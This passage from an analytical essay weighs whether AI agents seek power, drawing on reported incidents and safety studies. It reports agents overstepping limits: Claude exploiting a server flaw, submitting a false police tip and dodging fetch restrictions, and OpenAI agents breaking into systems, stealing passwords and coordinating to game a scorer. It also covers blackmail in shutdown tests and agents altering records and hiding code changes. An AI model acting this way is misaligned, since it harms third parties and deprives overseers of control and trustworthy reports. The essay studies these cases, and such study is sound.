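- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
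- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

The cases the review describes in detail came up during work such as web searches, scientific analysis and data collection, according to a summary from a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026) (On four kinds of unintended behaviour during evaluations of Claude). Most were examples of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude couldn't finish the task as instructed and worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

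The review is a collection of examples, so it can't provide a base rate. It shows that an agent can use methods nobody gave it, even in tasks unrelated to attacking computers. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal impact. It also thinks clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of them, although people give AI vague tasks every day.

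The case that got the most attention is poor evidence of power-seeking. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Submitting the tip form was a careless way of doing that task, and it gave Claude no access or resources it could use for anything else.

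### A plan or a habit

Bostrom argues that an AI will work out for itself that certain means are useful. OpenAI's report suggests another explanation, that training had already rewarded its agents for similar behaviour. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward, which made it more likely to do something similar again. In May, another agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI also found that agents probed computer systems outside their task more and more often over one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack.

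Reward can only strengthen something a model has already tried, so it doesn't explain the first attempt. OpenAI believes the message-writing grew out of training with an official tool for collaboration. But once a habit has been rewarded many times, a model can repeat it without working out again why it helps. This is closer to Hendrycks's argument than to Bostrom's, since a trait that nobody wanted spread during training because it came with high scores.

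The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the agents were mostly repeating a habit, developers could make the behaviour rarer by no longer rewarding it. If the agents were reasoning their way to the behaviour from the goal, it should keep appearing in any capable planner whose goal is blocked.

OpenAI's follow-up test gives some support to the more hopeful forecast. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products, and found that the models' tendency to attack computer systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. A model that seized every useful means regardless of its instructions would not have changed that much. But a hundredfold reduction can still leave many attacks. If 3% of runs led to an attack before, 0.03% would afterwards, or 300 in a million.

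In a smaller experiment, Anthropic tested whether its models had broken into real systems only because they thought they were in a simulation. It edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, then let Mythos 5 continue from there. Anthropic reports that the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but attacked anyway. One edited transcript can't show how often this happens, but it weakens the explanation that the models simply believed their instructions.

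### Tests of self-preservation

Researchers have mostly used invented scenarios to study whether AI models resist being shut down. In 2025, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where it might learn that someone planned to replace it, or that its goals conflicted. The Jerusalem Post reports that it used blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios tested. In one run, it read emails suggesting that it would be shut down and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The misconduct was most likely when the model faced replacement or conflicting goals, so that pressure seems to have contributed to it.

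These tests show that a model can act to protect its own survival, at least in a fictional scenario that threatens it and gives it a way to fight back. They are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere because the rate depends heavily on the situation, as it does when models copy themselves without being asked.

Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have not resorted to blackmail in these tests. Either training removed the behaviour, or the newer models have learned how to respond to a now-famous scenario. In either case, some of these models still misbehaved in other ways. Haiku 4.5 sent the false police tip, and the later Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in a fifth of the Institute's runs. In more recent simulations, Anthropic has also found agents altering records, hiding a code change and coaching a person acting on their behalf. It presents these as case studies, which are useful for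 designing tests but don't show how common the behaviour is.

### Narrow aims and large budgets

The incident on OpenAI's message board barely tests instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate aims. The agents had hundreds of different tasks between them and ended up pursuing the same few intermediate aims, as the thesis predicts, but the tasks differed mainly in which program the agent had to attack. All of the agents were trying to get a pass from the same scorer, and nearly all of them ran on the same model.

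None of these cases shows a lasting goal like the paperclip maximiser's. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face once it found no connection to the software it had to attack. Anthropic says that in its own four cases, Claude never stopped trying to solve the assigned exercise, never hid evidence and sometimes tried to end the task. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen passwords, some of OpenAI's remaining agents waited for access to return, and another posted on the board that its password no longer worked.

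The agent that started the message board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a bigger budget, so its aim outlasted its own run. There is no evidence that the aim would have outlasted the test. However, many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something external had ended their runs, so nobody knows what they would have done next.

The agents' narrow aims are less reassuring than they sound, because making as many paperclips as possible is a narrow aim too. An agent with an impossible task never finishes, so only its budget, its scruples or other people can limit what it does. Here the budgets let many agents run for days, the scruples were weak, and people were slow to act. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity on 27 June, but they decided they didn't need to stop the test. The company didn't connect its agents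 to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

OpenAI's agents spent days trying to make sure that correct flags would count, a little like Bostrom's AI that kept recounting its 32 paperclips. At least one agent, more than 90% sure that its flag was correct, judged that a further trick was more likely to ruin its result than improve it and deleted the trick minutes before submitting. It held back because of the risk to its own score, and that motive would not protect anyone if an agent had nothing to lose.

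A clearer test of a lasting goal would be whether an agent keeps gathering access and resources after it has succeeded at its task. ExploitGym couldn't show this because each run ended when the agent submitted its answer.
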